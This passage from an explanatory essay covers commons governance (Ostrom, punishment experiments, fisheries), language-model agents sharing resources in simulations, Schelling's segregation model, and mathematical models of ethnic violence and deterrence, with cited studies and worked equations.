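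In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed each citizen to send only as many cows to the shared alpine pasture as they could feed over the winter. Hay from a family's own land thus limited its use of the common land, and neighbours could easily count the cows. At Alanya in Turkey, about 100 fishers were fighting over the best spots in the early 1970s. After about ten years of trial and error, they agreed on a list of fishing sites, drew lots for them each September, and moved one site along every day so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced this rule themselves, since anyone who found someone else in his place had a strong reason to object.

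Ostrom also studied failures. At Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, elsewhere on the Turkish coast, fishers had no effective rules of this kind, and the newcomers competed away the profits much as Gordon had described. By comparing such cases, she arrived at eight design principles that the lasting arrangements had in common:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. Rules on use fit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
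3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and they are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have a cheap, local way to settle disputes.
7. Governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. For resources that are part of larger systems, organisation exists at several levels.

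Several of these principles directly change the games above. A clear boundary keeps $n$ from growing, while monitoring and penalties remove the extra point for defecting. The third and seventh principles have no counterpart in the equations, because Ostrom's users write their own rules, whereas the rules of a standard game are fixed.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies of such arrangements and found the principles well supported. But the principles describe what successful groups tend to have, and a group whose members already trust each other may find it easier both to adopt them and to spare the resource. Each of Ostrom's cases also involved only 50 to about 15,000 people in one country. The atmosphere has billions of users and cannot be closed off, so her evidence does not show that the same approach would work for it.

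Hardin himself narrowed his claim in a 1994 article, *The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons*. The narrower claim does not explain why some groups manage to organise and others do not, but experiments have tested some possible reasons.

### Talking and punishing in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, used almost exactly the game with $n$ users. Eight people invested tokens either at a fixed return or in a shared resource whose return fell as they invested more. The formula for eight selfish users predicts that they will keep 40 per cent of the best possible gain. In rounds where each person had many tokens to invest, real groups did worse and kept 21 per cent. The researchers then changed the rules:

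- One chance to talk raised the gain to 55 per cent, and repeated chances raised it to 73 per cent, although nobody could enforce a promise.
- Letting people fine each other without talking raised it to 37 per cent, but only 9 per cent was left after the fines and the cost of imposing them.
- Groups that talked once and chose to set up their own system of fines reached 93 per cent, or 90 per cent after costs.

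In the purely selfish model, a promise that nobody enforces should change nothing, so the effect of talking is a problem for that model. Other experiments have also found this effect. Balliet (2010) combined 45 results on communication in social dilemmas and found that it raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The increase was greater when people talked face to face than when they wrote.

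*Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) tested punishment among people who could not talk to each other. Each member of a group of four received 20 units of money to keep or invest in a joint project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 to each member, so the investor lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6. In half the rounds, members could pay 1 unit after investing to take 3 from another member. Nobody met the same people twice, so punishers could not hope to benefit later. In the last round without punishment, 76 per cent of people invested 5 units or fewer, while in the last round with punishment, 78 per cent invested 15 or more.

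Adding such fines to Helbing's game shows how they could work. Suppose that every cooperator who meets a defector pays 1 point to take 3 points away. On average cooperators now earn $6x$ and defectors $2 + 2x$, so that

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(4x-2).$$

Full cooperation is now stable, but so is full defection, and the tipping point between them is 50 per cent cooperators. The same rule can therefore succeed in one community and fail in another that starts with fewer cooperators. Even where it succeeds, a cooperator who leaves the punishing to others earns slightly more as long as some defectors remain. Fehr and Gächter's participants punished anyway, and many were angry with those who contributed little.

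People sometimes punish cooperators. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game in 16 cities, with groups that stayed together for ten rounds. When players could punish each other, they contributed an average of about 18 of 20 tokens in Boston but less than 6 in Athens. In cities with low contributions, people often punished those who had contributed more than they had themselves, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines. If defectors in Helbing's game also fine cooperators, giving up 1 point to take away 3, the tipping point rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

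Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, found the same damage in southern Europe in the standard game. But punishment worked well there when the smallest contribution decided the whole group's result, as the lowest stretch of a dike decides whether a village floods. So the harm does not come from culture alone. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* adds that the comparison of cities shows only a correlation. Antisocial punishment may have lowered cooperation, or something else may have caused both the punishment and the low cooperation.

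Later reviews make the average benefit of punishment look less certain. In a meta-analysis of 18 societies, Balliet and Van Lange found that punishment raised cooperation more in wealthier societies with high trust. According to the review *Punishment*, the same analysis found signs that journals had favoured positive results. The review also notes that in most experiments where punishment works, the people punished cannot retaliate. In a real fishery, someone reported by a neighbour might retaliate by cutting the neighbour's net.

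Paying the punisher can also undermine cooperation. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* combines four experiments in which 3,099 people decided whether to split $20 evenly with someone else while a third person could punish them. When the punisher was paid for punishing, the odds of an even split were about a fifth as high. Yet in Törbel the official who fined villagers for exceeding their quota kept half of each fine, and the arrangement lasted. Perhaps villagers trusted him more because, unlike strangers in an experiment, they had made the rule and could check his work.

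### The state of the world's fisheries

In its latest figures, published in June 2026, the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) classed 62.4 per cent of 2,665 fish stocks as sustainably fished and 37.6 per cent as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). A stock is a population of one species that biologists assess as a unit. In 1974 FAO classed about 90 per cent of the stocks it followed as sustainably fished.

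Overfishing has clearly grown since the 1970s, but the latest figures do not establish that the share of stocks fished sustainably has fallen in the past two years. *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026), by MSC, which certifies fisheries, compares the new figure with 64.5 per cent two years earlier and says that FAO's method accounts for part of the result. But 64.5 per cent comes from FAO's separate 2025 review, as Farming News' *FAO releases the most detailed global assessment of marine fish stocks* shows. The 2024 edition of the main report gave 62.3 per cent, based on about 500 stocks that FAO has since divided into smaller units.

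The world's catch has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s, and was about 92 million in 2024, according to FAO's *SOFIA 2026*. A steady total can hide the decline of some stocks as boats move on to others, as well as the loss of rent that concerned Gordon. The World Bank's *The Sunken Billions Revisited* (2017) estimated that sea fisheries earned net benefits of about $3 billion in 2012 and could have earned $86 billion a year with less fishing and larger stocks. The estimate is rough because it comes from a model that treats the world's fisheries as one, but it suggests that overuse has cost the industry nearly all its rent.

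Management seems to explain much of the difference between stocks. In the Northeast Pacific, where governments manage fishing closely, 92.7 per cent of stocks were sustainably fished in the 2025 review. Manuel Barange, who directs FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that illegal fishing is a problem but that "the biggest problem is insufficient management of fisheries". Large, valuable stocks such as tuna attract money for surveys and enforcement. For cheap fish such as Senegalese sardinella, he said, the same system would be "financially crippling". The overall sustainable share is therefore higher by weight than by number of stocks, at 72.6 per cent of the assessed catch. Hardin's remedy and Ostrom's both cost money to run, so a poor fishery may not be able to afford either.

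### Language models with a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) put AI agents in the same dilemma. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents run by a language model share a lake, a pasture or a river. In the lake version, the agents choose their catches each month and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. The agents can take 50 tonnes a month between them indefinitely, but the stock dies out if it falls below 5 tonnes. With GPT-4o, the best model of the time, the resource lasted all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs. With most of the other models, it never lasted that long. As in experiments with people, talking reduced overuse, in this case by 21 per cent.

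Newer models do better in some versions. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents with equal power shared a pool of money that also doubled each round, and ten of the 11 models sustained it in every run. But GPT-4o was one of the ten, so the game was probably easier than GovSim. Its payoffs support this, because agents also receive an equal share of whatever remains in the pool. An agent that takes three more dollars gains 1 point but immediately loses 0.75, so it has little reason to take more. When one agent could act last and take as much as it liked, GPT-5 went from sustaining the pool in every run to sustaining it in none.

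In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) comes closer to Ostrom's subject by letting agents write their own rules. Five agents shared a GovSim lake, and each needed 7 units of fish per round to stay in the game. Rehm tested eight models from the Claude 4.5, GPT-5.4 and other families. When fish were plentiful, groups without laws got through all 12 rounds with nobody starving in 52.5 per cent of runs. The rate was 75 per cent for groups that could propose and vote on binding laws, though the difference could be chance after correction for the number of comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed all five, the rates were 0 per cent without laws and 2.5 per cent with them. Agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest, but they almost always voted such laws down. A starting reserve of 100 units raised the success rate to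 27.5 per cent, mostly because the agents voted to share it out and nobody had to leave.

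## How can mild preferences divide a city?

The American economist Thomas Schelling showed that a city can become segregated even if its residents do not want to live apart and nobody forces them to. *Models of Segregation* (1969), which he wrote for the research organisation RAND, and his article *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) describe residents who accept mixed neighbourhoods but do not want to be too small a minority. Their moves can separate the groups almost completely. Helbing's claim about segregation depends largely on how well this model describes real cities.

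### Schelling's checkerboard

The model has four rules:

1. A grid of squares stands for a city. Members of two groups start on random squares, and some squares stay empty.
2. Each resident looks at the eight surrounding squares and works out what share of the neighbours there belong to their own group.
3. If that share is below a threshold, the resident is unhappy and moves to the nearest empty square where it would be high enough.
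4. Residents keep moving, one at a time, until all are happy or the unhappy ones have nowhere better to go.

In this small example, 11 residents each want at least a third of their neighbours to be like themselves. X and Y belong to group A, and dots mark empty squares.

```
Start              X has moved        Y has moved
Y  B  B  .  A      Y  B  B  .  A      .  B  B  .  A
B  X  .  A  A      B  .  .  A  A      B  .  Y  A  A
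B  B  .  .  A      B  B  X  .  A      B  B  X  .  A
```

At the start only X is unhappy, with one like neighbour out of six. Y has one out of three, which is just enough, but that neighbour is X. When X leaves, Y has none and has to move too. Everyone is then happy, and the groups live on opposite sides of the grid. The average share of like neighbours has risen from 64 to 76 per cent, although nobody wanted more than 33.

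Schelling worked by hand on a grid of 13 by 16 squares, about 30 per cent of them empty. These are some of his results:

| Share of like neighbours wanted | Sizes of the groups | Average share at the start | Average share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Equal | About 50% | About 80% |
| About a third | Equal | About 50% | Under 60% |
| About a third | Two to one | Minority 33%, majority 67% | Minority 67%, majority 80% |

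Later accounts sometimes overstate Schelling's result for a demand of one third. *Combining segregation and integration* (2014) says he found that this demand leads to global segregation, but he called the segregation at that level "slight" and used "striking" only for the result at one half.

Other versions of the model do segregate strongly when residents want about a third of their neighbours to be like them. In the one supplied with NetLogo, a popular simulation program, residents who want at least 30 per cent similar neighbours end up with about 70 per cent. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) describes a version with few empty squares, in which even happy residents may move if it leaves them no worse off. In that version, the groups separate if everyone accepts up to five unlike neighbours out of eight, but stay mixed if everyone accepts six. The outcome therefore depends on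 the rule for moving as well as on preferences, and modellers do not agree on that rule. *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (2026), for instance, sends unhappy residents to a random empty square, whether or not they will be happy there.

### Why the mixture comes apart

Some mixed patterns satisfy everyone. If all residents want half their neighbours to be like themselves, the two groups could alternate like the colours of a chessboard. But a random mixture leaves many residents outnumbered, and their moves push the groups apart, because residents leave when too few of their own group live nearby but never because too many do. Each departure also leaves nearby members of the same group with one fewer neighbour like themselves.

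Schelling's second model shows the instability more exactly. It treats a neighbourhood as a single unit, and residents differ in tolerance. The most tolerant accept up to two members of the other group for each of their own, the least tolerant accept none, and the rest are spread evenly in between. Suppose that 100 white and 50 black people would like to live there. The 25 most tolerant of each group could live together and all be satisfied. But with 25 black residents, up to 85 whites would be satisfied there, so more whites move in. The first to arrive makes the least tolerant black resident leave, which worsens the ratio for the other 24, and the process continues until no black residents remain.

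A mixture can be stable if people are tolerant enough. With groups of equal size and tolerances spread in this way, the median resident must be willing to be outnumbered by at least three to two.

### Residents who want a mixture

*Competition between collective and individual dynamics* (Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues, 2009) studies residents who actively prefer a balance. The basic model has only one group, living in blocks of 100 flats, and half of all flats are empty. A resident's satisfaction rises from 0 in an almost empty block to 1 in a half-full block, then falls to $m$, here set to 0.5, in a full one. If every block holds 50 people, everyone has a satisfaction of 1, the best possible outcome.

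Suppose one person leaves a block on a whim. The 49 who remain have a satisfaction of 0.98, and any of them could get 0.99 by moving to a block of 50. Whoever moves gains 0.01, but the 48 left behind fall to 0.96 and the 50 in the other block fall to 0.99, a combined loss of 1.46. Those still in the first block now have a stronger reason to leave, and eventually it empties. In a simulation with 36 blocks, everyone ended up in 20 blocks that were about 90 per cent full, with a satisfaction of about 0.6.

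Movers ignore the loss they cause to others, like the selfish users of a commons. Grauwin and colleagues therefore let residents give a weight $\alpha$ to that loss, from 0 for the selfish to 1 for those who care about everyone equally. In the long run the city stays evenly mixed if

$$\alpha > \frac{1}{3-2m},$$

which is one half in this example. A much smaller weight would prevent the single move above, but given enough time, chance moves could still empty whole blocks. An economist might expect that a tax would have to cover the full loss to others ($\alpha = 1$), but in this model half is enough. The team found the same change from segregated to mixed with two groups whose members care only about how many of their own group live nearby.

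However, these residents are unusually fussy. If they were equally happy in any block between 30 and 70 per cent full, one resident leaving a half-full block would give nobody else a reason to leave.

### Do real preferences tip?

In American surveys, most whites would not tolerate a neighbourhood more than 20 per cent black, while most blacks preferred one at least half black, according to Bruch and Mare's *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (2006). In *Residential Preferences and Neighborhood Racial Segregation* (1991), the geographer William Clark used survey answers to draw tolerance curves like Schelling's. He concluded that stable mixed neighbourhoods were unlikely, but he assumed that each person has a sharp threshold.

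Bruch and Mare replaced the threshold with a smooth preference, in which each additional neighbour from a person's own group makes a place slightly more attractive. Segregation largely disappeared in their simulation, but this result was wrong. In *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008) rebuilt the simulation twice, in different programming languages, and found high segregation unless people chose where to live almost at random.

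A city with two neighbourhoods shows why. Let $x$ be the share of whites who live in the first and, by symmetry, the share of blacks who live in the second. In each round people choose again, and

$$x_{\text{next}} = \frac{e^{\beta x}}{e^{\beta x} + e^{\beta(1-x)}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the preference compared with chance. An even mixture, $x = 0.5$, is always an equilibrium. Close to it, each round multiplies any deviation by $\beta/2$, so the mixture is stable if $\beta$ is below 2 and unstable above. Smooth preferences can therefore tip a city too. With $\beta = 1$, the value Bruch and Mare had concentrated on, a small deviation halves every round. With $\beta = 3$ it grows by half, and a city that starts at 51 per cent passes 90 per cent after 12 rounds and settles at 93 per cent.

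In *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), Bruch and Mare admitted an error in their code and accepted that realistic preferences can produce high segregation. They maintained that the shape of preferences matters, and their corrected simulation supports this. The simulated city became highly segregated when its residents had the preferences that black and white Detroit residents reported in 1992. If both groups had the black respondents' preferences, the city stayed almost fully mixed, scoring only about 0.1 on the index of dissimilarity, which runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete separation.

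The likely reason is that at least 85 per cent of black respondents were willing to live in neighbourhoods anywhere between 29 and 86 per cent white, so small changes in the mix gave them little reason to move. Van de Rijt and colleagues had found that even people who prefer diversity can segregate, but their simulated residents, like Grauwin's, were fully satisfied only at an exact balance. It is still unknown how wide the acceptable range must be to keep a neighbourhood mixed.

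The Detroit result only weakly supports the idea that *mild* preferences divide cities. White respondents liked a neighbourhood more the whiter it was, which is a much stronger preference than the one Schelling assumed.

Two studies looked for tipping in census data from 1970 to 2000 and reached different conclusions. In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein found that in most cities white residents began to leave rapidly once the minority share of a neighbourhood passed a threshold between 5 and 20 per cent. Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, found more white flight from mostly white neighbourhoods than from mixed ones, although the mixed ones should be unstable in Schelling's model. Neighbourhoods may well have thresholds without following the rest of the model. Dorn (2008), in *Price and Prejudice*, notes that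 the model omits house prices and expectations. Falling prices may attract new residents, while owners who expect a fall may sell early.

### Where people spend the day

Census data show where people live but not whom they meet. In *Human mobility networks reveal increased segregation in large cities*, Nilforoshan and colleagues (2023) used mobile phone locations from 9.6 million people in the United States to identify 1.6 billion occasions when two of them were near each other. They used these encounters to measure how much rich and poor people mix at home, at work and at leisure. Segregation measured this way was 67 per cent higher in the ten largest metropolitan areas than in those with fewer than 100,000 residents.

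One study attributes the greater segregation of large cities to the choice they offer. A small town may have one restaurant that everyone uses, while a large city has restaurants for every income. Segregation was lower where shopping centres and similar hubs lay between rich and poor neighbourhoods. This suggests that planners could change who meets whom without changing anyone's preferences, though the study compared existing cities and did not test the effect of moving a hub.

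Daily movement seems to reduce racial segregation. Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating experienced racial segregation in US cities using large-scale GPS data*, found that people were considerably less isolated from other groups during the day than they were where they lived. But cities with more segregated housing also tended to be more segregated during the day.

### Did preferences divide American cities?

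Schelling did not claim that they did. He left out organised discrimination and the sorting of people by income, and wrote that on grounds of civil rights and social equity his own subject might come third. Both omitted causes have left measurable traces:

- **Income and other household differences.** Bayer, McMillan and Rueben (2004), in *What Drives Racial Segregation?*, found that differences in income, education, language and similar traits could account for about 30 per cent of the segregation of black and white households in the San Francisco Bay Area, and for almost 95 per cent of that of Hispanic households.
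- **Discrimination by sellers and agents.** In a 2012 study for the US housing department, equally qualified black and white testers asked about the same homes. Agents told black buyers about 17 per cent fewer homes than they told white buyers.
- **Government policy.** In the 1930s a federal agency drew maps that graded neighbourhoods by lending risk, with many black areas in the lowest grade. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021) compared areas on either side of the boundaries and found that the maps increased segregation in later decades.

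Some critics therefore reject the model as an account of how American segregation arose. Farrell (2008), in *Collective Action and Racial Segregation*, quotes the view that Americans actively enforced segregation, which was not a by-product of innocent choices. The web page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of segregation in America.

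Schelling's model shows that segregation does not require strong prejudice, but a map of a divided city looks much the same whether mild preferences, hostile neighbours or lenders divided it. Schelling warned that we can usually infer little about individual motives from aggregate patterns. In *Social Physics*, Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026) raise a similar problem for agent-based models of the economy, which simulate many individual decision-makers. Many different settings of such a model can reproduce the same facts, so a good fit does not show which mechanism produced them.

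Preferences may better explain why segregation lasts than how it began. Clark's *Residential preferences and residential choices in a multiethnic context* (1992) concluded that people's preference for their own group and their habit of moving only short distances were likely to maintain existing patterns. Complete segregation is also stable in Schelling's model, because nobody wants to be the first to move into the other group's area. Schelling therefore thought that a segregated city might stay segregated even if all the economic differences between the groups disappeared.

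## When does contact between groups turn violent?

In Schelling's model, people who dislike the mix of their neighbourhood move out. In some real places they have fought instead, and Helbing counts conflict among the results of unstable interactions. Researchers have proposed three mechanisms for such violence, which can work together. Groups may have incompatible preferences, for instance about the language used in schools or whose holidays shops should close for, so that any public rule offends someone. They may retaliate for each other's attacks. Protest and violence may also spread by contagion, because people join more readily when others already have.

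### Richardson's arms race

The best-known model of mutual escalation comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove an ambulance in the First World War. Let $x$ and $y$ be the arms spending of two rival countries. Richardson's equations are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h.$$

The constants $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, $a$ and $b$ how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it, and $g$ and $h$ its standing grievances. The stability test used for traffic gives

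$$\lambda^2 + (a+b)\lambda + (ab - kl) = 0.$$

One solution is positive exactly when $kl > ab$, so spending runs away if the two reactions together outweigh the two restraints.

If the countries are alike, the growth rate is $k - a$. Suppose cost makes each country cut its spending by 20 per cent a year ($a = 0.2$). If each also adds 10 units a year for every 100 the other spends ($k = 0.1$), both settle at a steady level. If each adds 30 ($k = 0.3$), spending eventually doubles about every seven years. Settling the grievances would not stop this second race, because fear of the other side's weapons is enough to drive it.

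Richardson compared the model with military spending before 1914 by France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The yearly increase in their combined spending rose with the total almost exactly along a straight line, but the line had only four points. Later researchers had mixed results when they fitted the equations to other rivalries. The equations also describe only spending, and an arms race can end without a war, as the one between the United States and the Soviet Union did. Richardson thought the equations showed what people would do if they did not stop to think.

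### Epstein's rule for rebelling

Joshua Epstein's agent-based model of civil violence (2002) works by contagion. Agents and police officers move around a grid and see only the squares near them. Each agent has a level of hardship $H$ and an aversion to risk $R$, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. All agents share the same view of the government's legitimacy, $L$. An agent expects to be arrested with probability

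$$P = 1 - e^{-2.3\,C/A},$$

where $C$ is the number of police it can see and $A$ is the number of rebels, counting itself. It rebels if its grievance exceeds the risk by more than a threshold, which Epstein set at 0.1:

$$H(1-L) - RP > 0.1.$$

An agent with $H = 0.8$ and $R = 0.5$, in a country where $L = 0.5$, has a grievance of 0.4. If it can see one police officer and no other rebels, $P$ is 0.90 and the risk term is 0.45, so it stays quiet. If it can also see two other rebels, $P$ falls to 0.54 and the risk term to 0.27, so it joins them and makes rebelling safer for the next agent.

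Epstein's simulated country had long calm periods and sudden outbursts. A sudden loss of legitimacy set off a larger outburst than a bigger but gradual loss. During the gradual loss, the police could arrest the angriest agents a few at a time. In a second version, two groups kill each other's members, and $L$ is how far each group accepts the other's right to exist. Without peacekeepers, the groups coexisted at $L = 0.9$, but at $L = 0.8$ one wiped out the other. Epstein did not fit the model to any real conflict.

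The timing of real attacks offers some evidence of contagion or retaliation. If attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, the gaps between them follow an exponential distribution. In *Saving Human Lives*, Helbing and colleagues found this pattern in Baghdad before 2006 and after 2007, but in 2006 and 2007 the timing of one attack depended on that of others. Violence also clusters in space, but this may be because neighbouring places share the same causes. *Using Latent Networks to Improve Spatial Predictions* lists inequality between groups and shared ethnicity among the possible causes.

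### Can a map of groups predict violence?

*Global pattern formation and ethnic/cultural violence* (Lim, Metzler and Bar-Yam, *Science*, 2007) proposes that violence depends on how large an area each group occupies. As in Schelling's model, people prefer similar neighbours, and patches of each group form and grow like drops of oil separating from water. Where groups are thoroughly mixed, none can treat a street or square as its own. A group with a very large territory mostly runs its own affairs. Violence is most likely at intermediate sizes, where a group is big enough to impose its norms on public spaces but cannot stop others from breaking them. This is the mechanism of incompatible preferences, and geography affects where it leads to violence.

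Rutherford, Harmon and colleagues (2014), in *Good Fences*, a later paper from the same institute, explain how to find such places on a census map. A computer centres a circular filter on each location. The filter gives people near the centre a positive weight and people in a surrounding ring a negative weight:

$$m(r) = \left(1 - \frac{r^2}{r_c^2}\right)e^{-r^2/r_c^2},$$

where $r$ is the distance from the centre and $r_c$ is the radius of the most dangerous patch. The computer adds up the weighted share of one group, subtracts the weighted share of the others, and keeps the highest result for any group. An even mixture scores zero because the weights cancel out. At the centre of a round island of radius $R$, surrounded by another group, the score is proportional to

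$$\frac{R^2}{r_c^2}\,e^{-R^2/r_c^2}.$$

The score at the centre of an island is greatest when the island's radius, $R$, equals the radius of the dangerous patch, $r_c$. With a dangerous patch 24 kilometres across, the size used in most of the Swiss calculations, an island 8 kilometres across scores 27 per cent of the maximum, and one 72 kilometres across scores less than 1 per cent. A long straight border between two groups scores at most a third of the maximum, so the theory predicts more trouble where one group's territory juts into another's.

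For the former Yugoslavia, the correlation between predicted and reported violence was as high as 0.89. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) reports a correlation of about 0.9 for Yugoslavia and India, with patches 20 to 60 kilometres across. The researchers correlated a map of how close every location is to a predicted danger zone with a map of how close it is to reported violence. Such smooth maps can agree well even if the method misses many individual towns, so a correlation of 0.9 does not mean that the method identified 90 per cent of the violent towns. The researchers chose the patch size by comparing predictions with the reported violence, although they found that a wide range of sizes worked.

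### The critics and the reply

Weidmann and Duffy Toft (2010), in *Promises and Pitfalls in the Spatial Prediction of Ethnic Violence*, argued that Lim and colleagues had selected groups and regions in a biased way, compared their model with an inadequate null hypothesis, and used the wrong unit of analysis. They also found that the model did not generalise from one case to the other, which matters most for anyone who wants to use it in a new country. They concluded that the model added little to earlier research.

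The reply, *Advanced Mathematical Science of Ethnic Violence* (2010), reported additional tests and said they confirmed the original success. It also argued that the critics had accepted the main point by agreeing that homogeneous populations are not prone to ethnic violence. But that is a much weaker claim than the one about patches of intermediate size, because a place with only one group cannot have violence between groups.

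Later work from the institute shows that the result depends on the choice of region. The original Yugoslav test covered Croatia, Bosnia, Serbia and Montenegro. The 2011 version of *Good Fences* reports that adding Slovenia and Macedonia lowered the correlation to 0.72, because the method predicted violence along borders that the paper counts as peaceful. The correlation rose to 0.85 when the researchers assumed that political borders shield groups from each other. That may be true, but they added the assumption to a theory that had failed without it. Macedonia's border with Kosovo also did not stay peaceful, as ethnic Albanian insurgents fought government forces there in 2001.

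Switzerland was a newer test. The method predicts violence once scores reach a threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Without boundaries, the highest Swiss score is 0.48 for language groups and 0.57 for religious groups. Counting mountains and lakes as boundaries lowers the language score to 0.33, and counting the borders of cantons and smaller districts lowers the religious score to 0.20. The highest remaining language score was in the north-west of the canton of Bern, beside the Jura mountains, where separatists committed arson and bombings from the 1960s onwards. The match is impressive, but Rutherford and colleagues chose mountains for language and cantons for religion partly on the basis of initial analyses. If canton borders also count for language, the highest score falls to 0.22, which makes the violence harder to explain.

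### Leaders who wanted territory

*From Big Data To Important Information* describes ethnic violence as typically collective behaviour rather than the result of a leader's decision. Research on Bosnia suggests that leaders and armies mattered a great deal. Weidmann (2009), in *Critical Configurations*, found that both fighting between armed forces and attacks on civilians were likely wherever more than one group considered a place part of its territory. The groups were trying to create large areas inhabited only by their own members. Weidmann (2011) compared this explanation with one based on local resentment and fear, and found evidence for both.

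Both accounts predict violence where groups live close together, so it is hard to tell from a map alone which is right. However, they lead to different remedies. Drawing better boundaries should help if unclear ones cause the violence, but if armies are fighting to control territory, a plan for new boundaries may give them a reason to seize land before it takes effect. War also changes where groups live. Weidmann found that Bosnia's groups were less intermixed after the war in ways that reduced their competing claims, so a peaceful, segregated region may have become segregated through earlier violence.

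Self-government within a country also has drawbacks. *Territorial Autonomy and the Tradeoff between Civil and Communal Violence* covers all multi-ethnic countries between 1989 and 2019 and finds that groups in highly autonomous regions were less likely to fight the central government. The trade-off is that autonomy may increase communal violence, in which ethnic groups within a region fight each other. Cunningham and Weidmann give a possible reason in *Shared Space*. Groups in the same administrative unit compete for its resources and power, and autonomy gives them more to compete for.

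### Separation in Jerusalem

Evidence from cities links segregation to both less violence and more. *Group Segregation and Urban Violence* (Bhavnani, Donnay and colleagues, 2013) cites research that found more violence in the mixed neighbourhoods of Ahmedabad in 2002 than in the segregated ones. Yet researchers blamed high segregation for the 2001 riots in Bradford, Oldham and Burnley. In Belfast, segregation reduced hate crimes in the 1970s but helped harden Catholic and Protestant identities, which contributed to later violence.

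The team, which included Helbing, argued that the effect of contact depends on social distance, meaning how much distrust and hostility there is between groups. In their agent-based model, the probability that an encounter turns violent is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\tau - \Gamma)/\lambda}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the social distance and $\Gamma$ is the person's threshold for violence, both between 0 and 1, while $\lambda$ now sets how abruptly the probability changes. Exposure to violence lowers the threshold, and the threat of police intervention raises it. With $\Gamma = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, an encounter turns violent 12 per cent of the time at a social distance of 0.4 and 88 per cent of the time at 0.8. The same number of meetings can therefore lead to very different amounts of violence.

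Bhavnani and colleagues built the model on neighbourhood data from Jerusalem. They adjusted its parameters until the simulated violence matched the pattern across the city in 2001–2004 and in 2005–2009, then simulated possible futures, including several based on peace proposals. Mixing groups was promising when the social distance between them was small. When that distance was large, local segregation, limits on movement and divided political authority reduced violence more.

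This result follows partly from the formula, in which every meeting between hostile groups is dangerous. The Jerusalem data also show that the mechanism can reproduce much of the geographic pattern of the violence. The simulated futures cannot be tested against these data, because nobody has observed Jerusalem under the peace proposals. A new border might itself increase social distance.

### Why deterrence can fail

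Helbing and colleagues argue that the effect of fines on crime depends on how people react to each other. Without these reactions, a higher fine should reduce crime, because a crime that brings a gain $g$, and a fine $f$ with probability $p$, pays on average only when $g > pf$. In the researchers' simulation, criminals, inspectors and ordinary people occupy a grid and copy neighbours who do better. Criminals gain from ordinary people, and inspectors earn rewards by catching criminals. Where crime is rare, inspectors still pay the cost of inspecting but earn nothing, so they do worse than ordinary people and their numbers shrink. Crime then returns, and for some values of the costs and rewards this cycle never ends.

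The simulation shows that a higher fine does not always reduce crime, but real police officers draw salaries and do not quit whenever crime falls. Daniel Nagin's 2013 criminology review found that the likelihood of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment, which suggests raising that likelihood rather than the penalty. Helbing and colleagues also say that video surveillance rarely reduces crime significantly. A 2019 review by Eric Piza and colleagues found a modest average reduction of about 13 per cent.

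Their strongest wartime evidence comes from Baghdad between early 2004 and early 2006. They compared raids on homes, which often harmed or frightened bystanders, with more selective detentions in places with similar recent violence. Every two or three raids led to about one more bomb attack than detentions did, within roughly 3 kilometres and 10 to 12 days. This fits the idea that people who suffer from indiscriminate force start helping the other side. Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas (2011) likewise found that American bombing in Vietnam pushed villages towards the insurgents. But harsh force does not always provoke more attacks. Jason Lyall (2009) found that insurgent attacks in Chechnya fell by 24 per cent in villages that Russian forces had shelled, compared with similar villages they had not shelled.

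The evidence on retaliation is also disputed. Helbing and colleagues cite findings that Israelis and Palestinians each react to the other's attacks. The economists David Jaeger and Daniele Paserman (2008) found that Israeli violence predictably followed Palestinian violence, but not the reverse. Johannes Haushofer and colleagues (2010) found reactions on both sides when they also counted attacks that killed nobody, such as rocket fire. Whether researchers find a cycle of violence can thus depend on which events they count.

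Removing leaders has mixed results too. According to Helbing and colleagues, a study of Dutch cannabis networks found that arresting central figures failed to break up the networks and sometimes made them more efficient. But Patrick Johnston (2012) found that governments fighting insurgents were more likely to win after killing or capturing the insurgents' leader. Helbing and colleagues concluded that no study had convincingly shown whether the "war on terror" reduced or increased international terrorism.

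### Predicting where war continues and where it begins

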